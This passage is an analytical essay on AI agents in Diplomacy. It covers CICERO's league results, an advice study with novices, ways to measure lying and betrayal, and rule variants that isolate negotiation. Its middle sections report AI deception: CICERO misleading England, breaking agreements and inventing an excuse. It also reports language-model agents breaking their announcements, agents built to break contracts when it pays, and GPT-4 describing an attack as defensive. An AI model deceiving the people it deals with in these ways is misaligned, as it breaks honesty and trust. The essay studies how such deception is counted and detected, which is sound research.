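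The result is less convincing as evidence about Diplomacy players in general. A strong player who joins a new group can notice after a few games that people open differently or expect longer messages, and can adjust. The team finalised CICERO before it entered the league, and its dialogue model had access only to the current game. CICERO could respond to what people wrote and ordered within a game, but it would start the next one with the habits it had learned from webDiplomacy.

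People also need far less experience than CICERO did. At 91 messages a game, a player would have to play about 140,000 games to see as many messages as the training set contains. Someone who negotiates well after a few hundred games must be drawing on knowledge of people gained outside Diplomacy, which should still be useful on another site. CICERO had some outside knowledge too, since its language model was first trained on general internet text. But the league results don't show how much of its success depended on that knowledge and how much on webDiplomacy's customs.

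### Slower games, real tables and opponents who remember

Other settings can differ in turn length as well as in their players. Some of the team's training data evidently came from slow games, since a sample input in the supplement is labelled with a turn length of 1,440 minutes, or one day. But the dialogue model could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, including the board and recent orders as well as the conversations. In a slow game with long messages, much of what players had said would no longer fit, while a person could scroll up and reread it.

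A reader commenting on *On the Diplomacy AI* suspected that the team had chosen short turns because the model couldn't keep up a coherent conversation for longer. According to the paper, the team chose them so that people could finish a game within two hours. Slow turns don't necessarily hurt the planning, since SearchBot did well in no-press games that mostly took a month or two.

Face-to-face play changes the negotiation because players at a table can hear a hesitation or see two rivals leave the room together, while CICERO can only read and write text. CICERO's planner also assumes that conversations between other players are hidden from it, so it does not account for Germany and Russia being seen talking privately. A person could relay CICERO's side of the negotiation, which would at least show whether its proposals work when somebody else delivers them.

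CICERO's planner chooses orders with a low λ but, according to the supplement, assumes that opponents don't know this and think CICERO could be any type of player. That assumption was reasonable in a league with hidden usernames, but it would be wrong for people who had recognised CICERO over several games. They would probably also want to discuss those games, which CICERO's filters stop it from doing.

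The evidence is better for opponents who know that a machine is present. Diplodocus-High finished first in the 2022 no-press tournament, where its opponents knew that every game included an AI. According to Popular Science, CICERO's team did not think it was ready for players who could question it. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players who knew an AI was present, and CICERO still won most of its games, but each game included several copies of it.

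### What happened when CICERO advised people

Gu and colleagues gave CICERO's advice to a wider range of people than the 2022 league had included. Their experienced players came from webDiplomacy, from a rival site called Backstabbr and from in-person tournaments. Their novices came from university board-game clubs and had never played Diplomacy or learned its rules. In total, 41 players took part in 12 games.

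The adviser, called PHOLUS, computed what CICERO would do in the player's position. It could suggest a full set of orders, or a message and a recipient, and it updated its advice whenever the player sent a message. Each game had two to five people, with CICERO in the other seats, and lasted up to three hours with ten minutes per turn. Players received a $70 gift card and up to $29 more depending on their results.

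The advice a player saw, if any, changed at random every turn. The researchers used a regression to estimate how this affected the number of centres the player gained or lost, allowing for the player's power and experience and the stage of the game. They counted a centre as gained as soon as a unit entered it, even in spring, when the rules don't yet transfer it.

The differences between the kinds of advice were small. Turns without advice had a coefficient of about −0.05 centres, which would add up to about −0.7 centres over a 14-turn game.

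Players rarely accepted a suggested message as written, but they often put it into their own words. In a survey, they said the messages were useful for quick, simple exchanges but not for specific plans.

One game shows why a player might ignore PHOLUS's suggestions. The player controlling Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested pretending there had been a misunderstanding. The player instead asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and Turkey's support saved it. PHOLUS could also suggest attacking a player with whom its user wanted an alliance. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served CICERO's aims more than the player's.

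Gu and colleagues report that in the five games in which novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four of the seven players in a game usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice brings novices up to the level of experienced players and sometimes lets them do better.

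That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If each game had one novice, and each novice had an even chance of elimination, at most one would be eliminated about 19% of the time. The settings changed every turn, so no novice played a whole game without advice, and there is no direct comparison. The regression estimates how much advice helped on average, but not whether it helped novices more than veterans, because the factors that Gu and colleagues list include a player's experience and the kind of advice but no interaction between the two.

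The changing settings may also hide some of the benefit. A novice who learned something from the advice on one turn could still use it on the next turn, when no advice was shown. At the start of a turn, 80% of the orders that novices entered matched PHOLUS's suggestions. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that novices had similar ideas, but people who had just learned the rules may have copied the advice. By the end of the turn, the share that matched had fallen by about ten percentage points, so novices didn't follow the advice blindly.

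The study gives some reason to think that CICERO's planning works for other populations, since people with no connection to webDiplomacy could benefit from its orders. However, CICERO filled about half of the seats, so a novice who followed its advice was playing at a table where many of the players shared its habits. A table of seven people from Backstabbr, another Diplomacy site, would be a much harder test.

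Gu and colleagues write that CICERO "dominates" because it won eight of the 12 games. If the 41 players filled one seat each, CICERO held the other 43 seats and would have won about six games on average even if it played no better than they did. It would have won eight or more about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that CICERO outplayed this broader group.

### A test with players from elsewhere

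A fair test would keep the 2022 format and change only the people. Each game would have CICERO, one webDiplomacy regular and five people from Backstabbr, tournaments and clubs who had never played on webDiplomacy. Most of those five would need to be experienced, and webDiplomacy could check that they had no accounts. Usernames would stay hidden, turns would last five minutes and games would end after 1908, with sum-of-squares scoring.

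The webDiplomacy regular is included to address the objection that people also learn from their community. Like CICERO, the regular would bring one site's habits to a table of strangers. In the 2022 league, CICERO's average was 11.4 points higher than the average for the regulars, the 18 people who played at least five games with it.

With 120 games and the spread of 28 points per game estimated earlier, the margin of error would be about five points for CICERO's average and about eight points for its lead over the visitor. If the true lead were as large as in 2022, the test would detect it a little over 80% of the time. CICERO would pass if it averaged at least 19.3%, five points above an equal share, and beat the visitor by at least eight points.

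| CICERO's average | Visitor's average | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | CICERO's skill carries over to the new group. |
| 14% | 14% | CICERO lost its advantage but the person lost nothing, as the objection predicts. |
| 14% | 5% | Both did worse away from home, so local knowledge matters for people too. |
| 30% | 25% | The other five were too weak for a useful test. |

If nobody played more than three games, the researchers would need at least 200 people from outside webDiplomacy. The games would take 1,440 hours of people's time and cost about $50,000 at $70 per player per game.

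Participants should also agree beforehand to play in games that may include a machine, a choice Meta's opponents were not given. Knowing about this possibility would make them warier than the 2022 players, so if CICERO failed, the researchers would need to repeat the games under the same conditions with five webDiplomacy players in place of the outsiders. If CICERO failed against them too, suspicion or changes in the game since 2022 would be a likelier explanation than unfamiliar customs.

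## Promises, lies and betrayal

Meta's team called CICERO "largely honest and helpful", while its best-known critics called it "an expert liar". Both groups had studied its messages, and they disagree partly because they count different things as dishonest.

### How often people lie

In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues had people play twelve games of Diplomacy and mark each message they sent as true or false. A lie was a statement the sender knew to be false and made to deceive the recipient. Recipients marked the messages they suspected. Players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies.

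Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted these lies in 2025 and classed only 286 as false statements about moves. They also found a few dozen cases each of feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information, and put more than half the lies in a miscellaneous group. Comparing messages only with orders would therefore probably miss about two thirds of what players considered lies.

How often people lie in Diplomacy varies. In the 2024 games between people and CICERO, players marked only 2.0% of their messages to other people as lies, even though the definition of lying was broader and included hedging about an alliance. Recipients caught five of these lies, little better than the about three they would have caught by making the same number of accusations at random.

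A player can betray another without lying. Niculae and colleagues identified betrayals from orders alone, in 249 games with 145,000 messages. They counted two players as friends if the players had supported each other's units in consecutive acts over at least three seasons. They counted the friendship as ending in betrayal if at least two hostile acts, such as invasions, followed, and they labeled whoever attacked first the betrayer. Friendships turned into hostility about five times as often as the reverse. A friendship of two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% after ten or more.

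The researchers paired each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar point in a game, that never ended in betrayal. They compared the messages sent while both players still seemed friendly. Future betrayers wrote more positively than their victims and said less about future plans. In one exchange, Austria called Germany's joint plan "perfect", thanked its ally and immediately invaded. As a betrayal came closer, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests.

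These signs are faint. A program that used them classified 57% of 1,375 seasons correctly, compared with 52% for always guessing that the friendship would last. The paper claims the program outperformed the players, but this is largely because the researchers chose only betrayals in which the victim was still helping the betrayer. That left out players who saw an attack coming and stopped helping in time.

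### What CICERO told England

Meta bases its claim about CICERO's honesty on the link between the program's messages and its planned orders. Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab".

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed game transcripts and disagreed. Their main example comes from a game in which CICERO, playing France, finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

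1. France and Germany decide to invade the North Sea.
2. France tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea.
3. Once England is convinced, France tells Germany that they are ready to attack.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it had made the plan with Germany before it reassured England.

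That would be strong evidence of a lie if a human were playing France, but it is weaker evidence against CICERO, which calculated a new plan whenever it sent or received a message. After talking to Germany, CICERO might have planned to attack, then dropped the plan while talking to England and returned to it when Germany wrote again. The promise would then have matched the plan when CICERO made it. Meta does not appear to have replied to this example, but its account of the design allows this defence.

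The double reversal isn't needed, though. An offer to help if somebody invades doesn't name an order for the current turn. The dialogue model could have written it because friendly French players often say such things, while the planner went on preparing the attack. The filters would have had little reason to block it, and the one that discarded the drafts least useful to CICERO may even have made the promise more likely to be sent. England would have been misled just as badly, even though no part of the software had planned a false alliance.

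The intents that controlled CICERO's messages could help settle whether it was already planning the attack when, playing France, it reassured England. If it was, a change of plan can't explain the message. If it was planning something else, Park and colleagues are wrong to call the deception premeditated. They cite only the messages, which are compatible with both possibilities.

In another of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with England to keep a zone free of units, then proposed to Germany soon afterwards that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, it replied, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me." CICERO may well have meant both agreements when it made them, but its planner gave promises so little weight that a slightly better alternative could be enough to make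 it break them. After its servers went down for ten minutes in another game, CICERO claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That was plainly false, but there was no planned order to compare it with.

"Largely honest" is a fair description of what CICERO said about specific moves, since in the 2024 count it broke such commitments no more often than people did. "Never intentionally backstab" is much harder to defend. Even if CICERO means a promise when it makes it, an ally still needs it to keep the agreement when the attack is due. Park and colleagues show that CICERO misled people, but they give no rate. Their definition of deception requires it to be systematic, which a handful of examples can't establish.

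### Three counts of the same promise

Researchers commonly count deceit by asking speakers to mark their own lies, comparing messages with the orders that follow, or comparing messages with a private record of what the speaker intended. An example from the 2024 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues shows how these methods differ. England offers to support a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden, and Germany agrees to move there.

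| What Germany plans and does | Germany's own label | Broken commitment | Conflict with recorded intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to attack Norway and does | Lie | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to enter Sweden, but later moves to Denmark to stop France and tells nobody | Truth | Yes | No |
| Plans to enter Sweden, but enters the wrong order | Truth | Yes | No |
| Plans to attack Norway, but changes its mind and enters Sweden | Lie | No | Yes |

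The table assumes that Germany labels its messages honestly, so the labels match its recorded intent in all four rows. Checking for broken commitments instead would flag two rows where Germany was honest and miss one where it lied. But players can forget to mark a lie or prefer not to admit it, while orders are public and easy to check. A broken commitment can also hurt England whatever the reason for it, which is why Wongkamjan and colleagues count the unannounced move to Denmark as deception, even though Germany may not have intended to deceive anyone.

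Even a recorded plan doesn't help detect false friendship. If Germany's player writes "We're in this together" while planning to attack Norway, the player would probably mark the message as a lie, but the message names no order to compare with the plan.

In the 2024 games, people entered their plans before the conversation began, so a promise that contradicted a player's recorded plan could reflect an honest change of plan rather than a lie. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to record the plan just before each promise. CICERO's intents come close to this because they controlled each message as CICERO wrote it.

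### Offers that are too good to be true

A player who receives an offer can't see the sender's plan or future orders. CTRL-D, a detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025, therefore estimates what each side would gain if the offer were a trap. It uses CICERO's value model to calculate three quantities. The recipient is i and the proposer is j. Their own plans are aᵢ and aⱼ, the orders in the proposal are âᵢ and âⱼ, and u is a player's expected score.

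| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ) | The recipient's gain from accepting if the proposer keeps the promise |
| Switch | uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ) | The recipient's loss if they accept and the proposer breaks the promise |
| Edge | uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) | The proposer's gain from being believed |

In the earlier position, France promises to support England's attack on the Ruhr but could seize Belgium instead. Suppose England expects a score of 17% if it attacks with French support, 14% if it stays in Belgium, and 9% if it attacks and France takes Belgium. The bait is then 3 percentage points (17 − 14) and the switch is 8 (17 − 9). If France expects 18% from attacking an undefended Belgium and 14% from attacking a defended one, its edge is 4 points. A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

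The team tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, including 80 lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. A small Llama model given the same task flagged 455 messages, but only 9.5% of those were lies, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging messages at random.

CTRL-D's 95% precision is impressive but uncertain. It flagged only 20 messages, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. It also missed 61 of the 80 lies, a poor result given the paper's stated aim of catching as many lies as possible. In 41 of the missed lies, the software found no proposal to evaluate. Correcting its reading of the others by hand raised the share of lies it caught only from 24% to 30%.

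CTRL-D's one false alarm came when Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian attack if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. CTRL-D measures how tempting a betrayal would be, so it can be wrong when a player resists the temptation. CICERO's value model makes this error more likely because it doesn't account for how breaking a promise reduces later trust.

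On Meta's much larger collection of games, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed about 73% of the flags they checked. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95%, and some of the drop may come from the different definition of a lie. In Peskov's games a lie was whatever the sender had marked as one, while in Meta's data the reviewers compared the promise with the sender's final orders.

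### Writing down the plan before the promise

With language models, researchers can record a plan before every announcement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, did this with GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of simple games. In each round an agent first wrote a private plan, then announced an action to the group, and finally chose what to do after seeing everyone's announcements. The researchers could then calculate

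premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the plan / all broken announcements

In the table of Germany's possible moves, three rows contain a broken commitment and only one of those was planned, so the share of broken commitments that were planned would be one third. That share was above 90% in the games where models broke their announcements most often, but only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses. In most of the cases where GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in that game, it had changed its plan after hearing from the other players.

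How often a model broke its word also depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% of the time in Weakest Link, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. A model's lying rate in Diplomacy would therefore be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

The Diner's Dilemma also shows that a broken announcement need not hurt anybody. Five diners split a bill, and each does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. But each gets 3 points if all five order the cheap meal and only 2 if all order the expensive one. Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99 points. GPT agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and got 2.00. The two groups would look nearly equally dishonest if judged only by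 how many promises they broke.

The study's main weakness is the private plan, which a model writes on request and which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect the process behind the model's choice. The prompt also asks separately what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two may differ. The software then shows the model its own plan before it makes its announcement and again before it acts. These features may make models deceive more consistently.

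In a follow-up study, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could write freely or stay silent. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Of the deceptive rounds that the researchers classified as either planned or impulsive, about 19% were planned among agents with shared goals and 80% among competing agents. In 61% to 93% of planned rounds, the agents sent no deceptive messages and withheld information instead. Similarly, a true statement from CICERO about France's next move would not have helped England if it left out the deal with Germany.

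Researchers can also look for deceit without relying on a written plan. *Among Us*, a 2025 study named after a video game with hidden impostors, trained detectors on the internal activity of language models as they processed text. The detectors separated deceptive from honest statements with scores above 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when lies are rare, even a good detector can produce many false alarms. If 5% of messages are lies, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest messages, only about a third of the messages it flags will be lies. Researchers also couldn't use this method on the human players in a mixed game.

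### When a betrayer has no reputation to lose

CICERO's league hid usernames, so betraying an ally could hurt a player only in that same game. Suppose an attack on an ally adds 6 percentage points to a player's score and, if people remember it, lowers the player's score by 2 points in each later game. The attack raises the player's total if fewer than three later games are affected. In an anonymous league, no later games are affected, so even a small gain is worth taking.

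Researchers can still learn a good deal about betrayal from one-off games. Alliances form and break within a single game, as in the friendships that Niculae and colleagues studied, and players have reason to hide their plans. But one-off games are a poor basis for predicting how often a player would betray people it will meet again. CICERO could break its word less often than people do in anonymous games, yet more often than people do in a club where players know each other. People could become more reliable in the club because they would have a reputation to protect, but CICERO, as Meta built it, would not, since its planner had no way to value a reputation.

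But repeated contact doesn't make every player honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, while groups of GPT agents kept breaking at least 90% for all ten rounds. When Shi and colleagues mixed the two models, both soon began truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although they cooperated no more than before.

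People may also treat a machine differently from a person, even after several rounds together. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. It found that people cooperated with AI at high rates but relied on conditional rules instead of developing the trust they built with other people.

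In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had language models play repeated games of Avalon, a game of hidden roles, while remembering earlier games. A Diplomacy league could similarly let half its players build a history by keeping their usernames visible across a season, while hiding the usernames of the rest. If the named players betrayed their allies less often, the difference would show how much of the betrayal in anonymous games is due to anonymity.

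## Rule changes that isolate negotiating and cooperative skill

A player's final centre count in Diplomacy reflects tactics, negotiation and luck. Of three players who finish with five centres, one may have given poor orders but talked a neighbour into an alliance, another may have had excellent tactics but no allies, and the third may have been good at neither but had neighbours who attacked each other. Playing more games would average out the luck, but the score would still combine tactics and negotiation.

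Researchers can try to separate tactical skill from negotiating skill by changing the rules. The two-player game between France and Austria isolates tactics because neither player has anyone to ally with. Isolating negotiation is harder, and each attempt involves a trade-off.

| Rule change | What stays fixed | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts replace conversation | How agents choose their orders | The value of making, keeping and breaking deals | Persuasion, and deals that last longer than a turn |
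| Organisers supply the tactics | The program that picks moves | The entrants' negotiating programs | Tactics and negotiation that develop together |
| Players score for disarming (Welfare Diplomacy) | The map and the way units fight | Whether players find and protect an arrangement that suits everyone | A single winner, and a pool of skilled human players |
| Players lose the ability to send messages | The agents and the scoring | The total effect of communication | Any sign of which part of communication mattered |

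### Contracts instead of conversation

Programs negotiated in Diplomacy long before they could write English. According to Gu and colleagues, a group of programmers released DAIDE in 2002, a protocol with a formal language in which programs could negotiate and describe moves. A formal language removes any advantage from writing well. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) limited negotiation further, to contracts about the next turn.

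The team, mostly at DeepMind, started with agents that had learned to play without messages, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They stopped the training and gave some of the agents one of two negotiation procedures. All the agents therefore judged positions and chose orders in the same way, but only some could make deals.

- **Mutual Proposal.** The only possible contract is a peace between two players, and it takes effect if both propose it. Neither may then move into a region the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so.
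- **Propose-Choose.** Each player can offer every other player a contract that lists all the orders both of them would give next turn. Each then chooses one contract from those they have offered or received, and it takes effect only if the other party chooses it too. A player can make at most one deal per turn, so a greedy offer is likely to lose out to a better one.

To find good contracts, an agent simulates the next turn with and without each deal. It looks for the contract D with the largest product of the two players' gains:

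(uᵢ(D) − uᵢ(no deal)) × (uⱼ(D) − uⱼ(no deal))

Here u is a player's estimated chance of winning. Suppose one contract would raise England's chance by 6 percentage points and Germany's by 1, while another would raise both by 3. The products of the gains are 6 and 9, so the agent prefers the second contract, although the first has the larger total gain. Game theorists call the contract with the largest product the Nash bargaining solution.

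In the first experiments, contracts were binding. With peace contracts, negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents, and with contracts that specified every order, up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators and was largest when six played against one silent agent. If we treat each game as one win divided among the players, these ratios imply the following win rates.

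| Contract | Each of the six negotiators | The silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Peace | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| All orders | 15.6% | 6.3% |

With full contracts, each negotiator gains only 1.3 percentage points, while the silent agent loses 8. The figure of 2.49 therefore reflects the loss from being the only player without a deal more than a good negotiator's gain among other good negotiators.

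### Breaking contracts and punishing those who do

Agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding, so Kramár and colleagues next let some agents break theirs. A "simple deviator" signs contracts and then chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the orders that best exploit this. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators that always kept their contracts. A lone player that wins three times as often as each of the other six wins a third of all games.

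The team tested two defences. In the milder one, an agent makes no more deals with a player who has broken a contract with it. In the harsher one, the agent also tries to harm that player for the rest of the game by choosing the orders that maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the contract-breaker's, and α sets how much it cares about revenge. The team set α to 1. Suppose Austria has broken a contract with Italy. One set of orders would leave Italy with a 16% chance and Austria with 20%, and another would leave them with 14% and 12%. Italy would normally prefer the first. With α at 1 the two options are worth −4 and +2, so Italy gives up two points of its own to cost Austria eight. CICERO's planner had no such term.

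Refusing further deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The harsher sanctions worked better. Whenever sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent.

A conditional deviator is an easy target for sanctions because it breaks contracts for even a slight gain and makes enemies early. The team therefore built a more patient version that keeps every contract until betrayal would gain it enough and the other players are too weak to punish it. They tuned the thresholds for gain and weakness against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each combination.

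| Best patient deviator | Peace contracts | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Wins in games with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions removed nearly all the benefit of betrayal. With peace contracts, the patient deviator, which waits until its opponents are weak before betraying them, would win about 14.5% of games, compared with about 14.3% for each sanctioning agent. Its success in games where it betrays is weak evidence that betrayal wins games, because it may have won many of them anyway.

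The experiment also shows a problem with measuring honesty by counting broken promises. This agent keeps 99.8% of its contracts, but only because it has not found a good moment to break them. To distinguish it from an honest agent, a researcher would have to look at the few turns when cheating was both profitable and safe.

Sanctions also hurt the player who imposes them, so an agent might do better by letting others do the punishing. If enough agents stopped punishing, betrayal would become advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, and suggested that repeated games against the same opponents might make it more stable.

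These results are hard to apply to people because each agent estimated what a contract was worth to its partner using the same neural network that the partner used. Those estimates could be badly wrong for a human partner, who might want a draw or hold a grudge. The contracts also leave out most of what people do in a negotiation, such as feigning friendship, passing on a rumour or suggesting a plan for the next three years.

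### A league with supplied tactics

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest for programs that bargain, applied the same idea to entries from different teams. In its Diplomacy league, the organisers supplied the tactics and each team wrote only the negotiation, so if two entries score differently over enough games, negotiation is the likely reason.

*The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, by de Jonge and colleagues, reports that most entrants gained little from negotiating. The organisers' results page, IIIA-CSIC's *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*, lists Frigate, a program by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, as the 2017 winner. The 2018 challenge had no winner, and Kawata and Fujita won again in 2019.

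DeepMind's agents gained a good deal from negotiation a few years later, so these poor results don't show that it is of little use in Diplomacy. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepMind's negotiators dealt with copies of themselves, which valued contracts the same way they did. Another team's program may misjudge a sensible offer and reject it.

Supplying the tactics may also limit what negotiation can achieve. A promise of support is useful only if the program that picks the moves can build an attack around it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own agents, whose tactics came from games without communication. Human players learn tactics and negotiation together, and choose their positions partly for the deals those positions will make possible. The best negotiator in a league that fixes the tactics might not be the best with other tactics.

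### Points for disarming

Both of those designs keep the standard goal, so any deal between two players comes at the expense of the other five. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the goal. Every winter, players score one point for each supply centre they own beyond their number of units, so someone with five centres and two units scores three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner. Players try to collect as many points as they can, and one player can do well without anyone else doing badly.

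Players therefore want few units, but a player without units can't defend any centres. Suppose only England and Germany are left, each with three centres and three units, and there are three winters to go. Each can disband everything in the first winter or stay armed until it is safe to disband. Neither can break through while both stay armed, but if only one disbands, the other takes all three of its centres within a year.

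| | Germany disarms | Germany stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **England disarms** | 9 points each | England 3, Germany 12 |
| **England stays armed** | England 12, Germany 3 | 3 points each |

If England and Germany both disarm, they each score three points in each of the three winters. If both stay armed, they score only in the last winter, when they can safely disband. If only Germany stays armed, England scores three points in the first winter and then loses everything. Germany scores nothing that winter, but then disbands its army and scores six points in each of the next two winters.

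England never does worse by staying armed than by disarming, and it does better by staying armed if Germany disarms. The same is true for Germany. But if both stay armed, they get three points each instead of the nine each they would get if both disarmed. Welfare Diplomacy should measure how well players can reach mutual disarmament and maintain it.

Other players can make that easier, because they can punish a cheater. Mukobi and colleagues prove this for a simplified map with at least six players, each with one home centre and one neutral centre next to it. If everyone disarms in the same year and would rearm against anyone who cheated, nobody gains by cheating, and the earlier they disarm, the better for all of them. The one exception is disarming with exactly two years left, because a cheater needs two years to come out ahead and the others need a third to take the gains back.

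### Peaceful models that an attacker could exploit

Mukobi and colleagues had six language models play, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All six date from 2023 or earlier, and far stronger models have since replaced them. One model filled all seven seats in each game, which lasted ten years with three rounds of messages per turn. The team measured welfare by the geometric mean of the players' points per year, which is zero if even one player scores nothing. The best possible result on the normal map is about 4.8, which players reach if six of them take five centres each, the seventh takes four, and everyone disbands their units in the first winter.

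GPT-4 did best, and Claude 2.0 also did better than players who chose their orders at random. Many of the other models did no better than random. The team ran only five games for each model because a game typically used more than three million prompt tokens.

A high score could mean that GPT-4 was good at cooperating, or only that it was peaceful by default. To distinguish the two, the researchers added an "exploiter". It copies GPT-4's behaviour until the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or until three years have passed. Then it switches to a program trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary no-press Diplomacy, and attacks. Once it has more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it disarms and collects points.

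A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The size of the gain is uncertain because the team tried the exploiter once as each of five powers and reported the largest gain. Even if exploiting brought no gain on average, the largest of five results would probably be positive by chance.

The players' private reasoning is more convincing evidence. In one game, Germany had just taken an English home centre and England had no units left, yet England praised Germany in its notes for keeping its non-aggression pacts. In another, Russia captured all of Turkey's centres, and Turkey still wrote that it had "maximized my welfare points". GPT-4 could reach the nine points in the example above, but it couldn't protect them. These players would have scored highly on a test that measured only welfare.

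The exploiter's attacks succeeded partly because a specialised program was better at moving units, so tactics still affect the result alongside bargaining. The team had first tried telling language models to exploit the others, and this worked much less well.

The rule change also greatly affected how GPT-4 played. In standard games it captured more centres from other players and often described its attacks as defensive. Playing as Germany, for example, it told France that a move on Brest was "a defensive move, not an offensive one". In the Welfare Diplomacy games that the researchers read closely, GPT-4 players did not consider attacking anyone unless an exploiter was present, and when one was, they mostly failed to defend themselves.

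Human players expected the game to go differently. The team posted the rules on several Diplomacy forums, and the people who replied thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would agree on peace early and stick to it. They predicted an ordinary land grab, some disarmament deals in the middle of the game, and betrayals near the end. None of them had played the variant, so they were guessing. If they are right, GPT-4's early disarmament would be a poor strategy against people.

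### The same agents with and without messages

The simplest way to test negotiation is to remove messages. In the standard game, seven identical agents have an average score of 14.3% whether or not they can send messages. Researchers therefore have to silence only some players, as DeepMind's team did, or compare two different agents, as Duffy and colleagues did with o3 and Kimi-K2. In Welfare Diplomacy, the players' total score can rise or fall, so researchers can compare games where everyone can talk with games where nobody can.

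Mukobi and colleagues found that welfare was much lower without messages and tended to rise with more rounds of them. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) found a similar result with a newer model in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*. They had seven copies of Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, play four-year games with real messages, no messages or random messages. Welfare was highest with real messages. Random messages did not have the same effect, so the content must have mattered, not just the contact between players. But the researchers ran only five games of each kind and did not test whether an exploiter could take advantage of Gemma as it had of GPT-4.

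This seems to conflict with Wongkamjan and colleagues' finding that, in games among copies of CICERO, real messages did not earn significantly more centres than random ones, but the two studies measured different things. Talk that helps everybody coordinate can raise everybody's score in Welfare Diplomacy, while it may not affect anyone's centre count in standard Diplomacy.

Mohammed and colleagues, who were mainly interested in translation, used a subtler method than silence. They had four powers write in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with a translation program between the groups. Over 75 games welfare changed little, but the number of failed orders and clashes between units varied more. In 46 cases the program turned "disarmament" into "armament", and games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes. The correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation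 and doesn't prove that the errors caused the clashes. Still, a researcher could insert such errors on purpose to change the meaning of one message while leaving the rest of the conversation intact.

Results may differ between games with and without messages for several reasons besides negotiating skill. Removing messages silences the opponents too, so a player may do worse because its neighbours can no longer coordinate with one another. It also gives a language model less text to read. In the 2023 games, models made slightly fewer basic errors with fewer messages, and the researchers suspected that there was less in the prompt to confuse them. Writing messages may also help a model think. Researchers could test this by letting a model write to its neighbours as usual but never delivering the messages.

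The size of the difference also depends on the agent's tactical skill. Suppose we tested an agent with weak and strong tactics, with its messages on and off, and got these average scores.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tactics | 8% | 10% |
| Strong tactics | 14% | 26% |

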